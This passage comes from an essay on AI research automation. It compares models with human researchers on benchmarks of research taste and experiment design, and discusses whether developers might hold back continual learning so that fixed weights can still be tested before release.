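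The comparison gives the agents an advantage. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. Any luck in the scoring would make that method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour rather than a direct contest, with people choosing what to measure and agents searching for methods. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

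Models do much worse when they have to judge research without a score. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been hardly better than chance. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got about 4 of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing.

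The human standard is less reliable than the 77% suggests. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by letting them confer and then keeping only the pairs on which they felt confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the preferred ones may not be the ones that would have worked.

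*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts by the actual results of experiments they designed. A model or an expert designed a series of experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is slightly better than the best expert attempts. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

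These results are compatible with Baig and colleagues' because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and made them easy to check. A model only had to choose the next experiment, and it soon got feedback on whether that experiment had helped. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), models had to come up with their own proposals and again did worse. Across more than 90,000 proposals, they were fairly good at finding the directions human researchers were working on, but much worse at turning those directions into the concrete approaches people went on to pursue. In a blind review, experts rated the models' proposals furthest behind human papers on expected chance of success.

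The search for a learning method falls between these kinds of task. Parts of it are easy to score. Shenfeld and colleagues could measure what a model had learned and what it had forgotten, so automated researchers could presumably improve on self-distillation much as they reduced deception. A test that measures six months of learning on the job is harder to design. Chen and colleagues found that agents working towards a single test produced methods that didn't carry over to others, so thousands of agents working towards a poor test of learning could produce methods of little use. A realistic test might also take months to run, although developers could simulate some jobs faster.

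If Byrnes is right about fixed weights, automated researchers will struggle to find the missing method if it depends on a long chain of new concepts. His doubts about retraining language models on their own work also suggest that he expects the method to be quite different from today's. But the candidates described above mostly recombine known ideas. Tandon and colleagues, for example, combined an old way of training a model on the text it reads with an established way of preparing a network to learn. If the missing method is a similar recombination, automated researchers could find it without first having the ability they are looking for.

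I would be wrong to read much certainty into either case.

### Withholding the ability on purpose

Developers might also choose not to add the ability. In February 2026 Amodei said he was sceptical that continual learning was needed, and suggested that one way to make AI systems safe might be not to let them learn continually. He mentioned this as a possible subject for an international treaty. He strongly doubted that a treaty would work, but thought one that ruled out a particular line of development was at least "not dead on arrival".

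A company tests a model before releasing it, and the results apply to the weights it tested. If a million copies then changed their weights, each in a different workplace, the company would have to keep testing them all. With fixed weights, it could approve each new skill before any customer received it. Models would still take over new jobs, but only after a delay for retraining.

This is perhaps the most plausible way for machines to remain able to do every existing job but not new ones. It would be hard to maintain, though. Companies would have to give up a valuable product, and Anthropic itself was working on continual learning when Amodei made the suggestion. Anyone can add a system like Doc-to-LoRA to a model whose weights are public. Models with fixed weights already use notes to learn unfamiliar games, so a rule against changing weights would also have to limit what a model may write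 down and read back.
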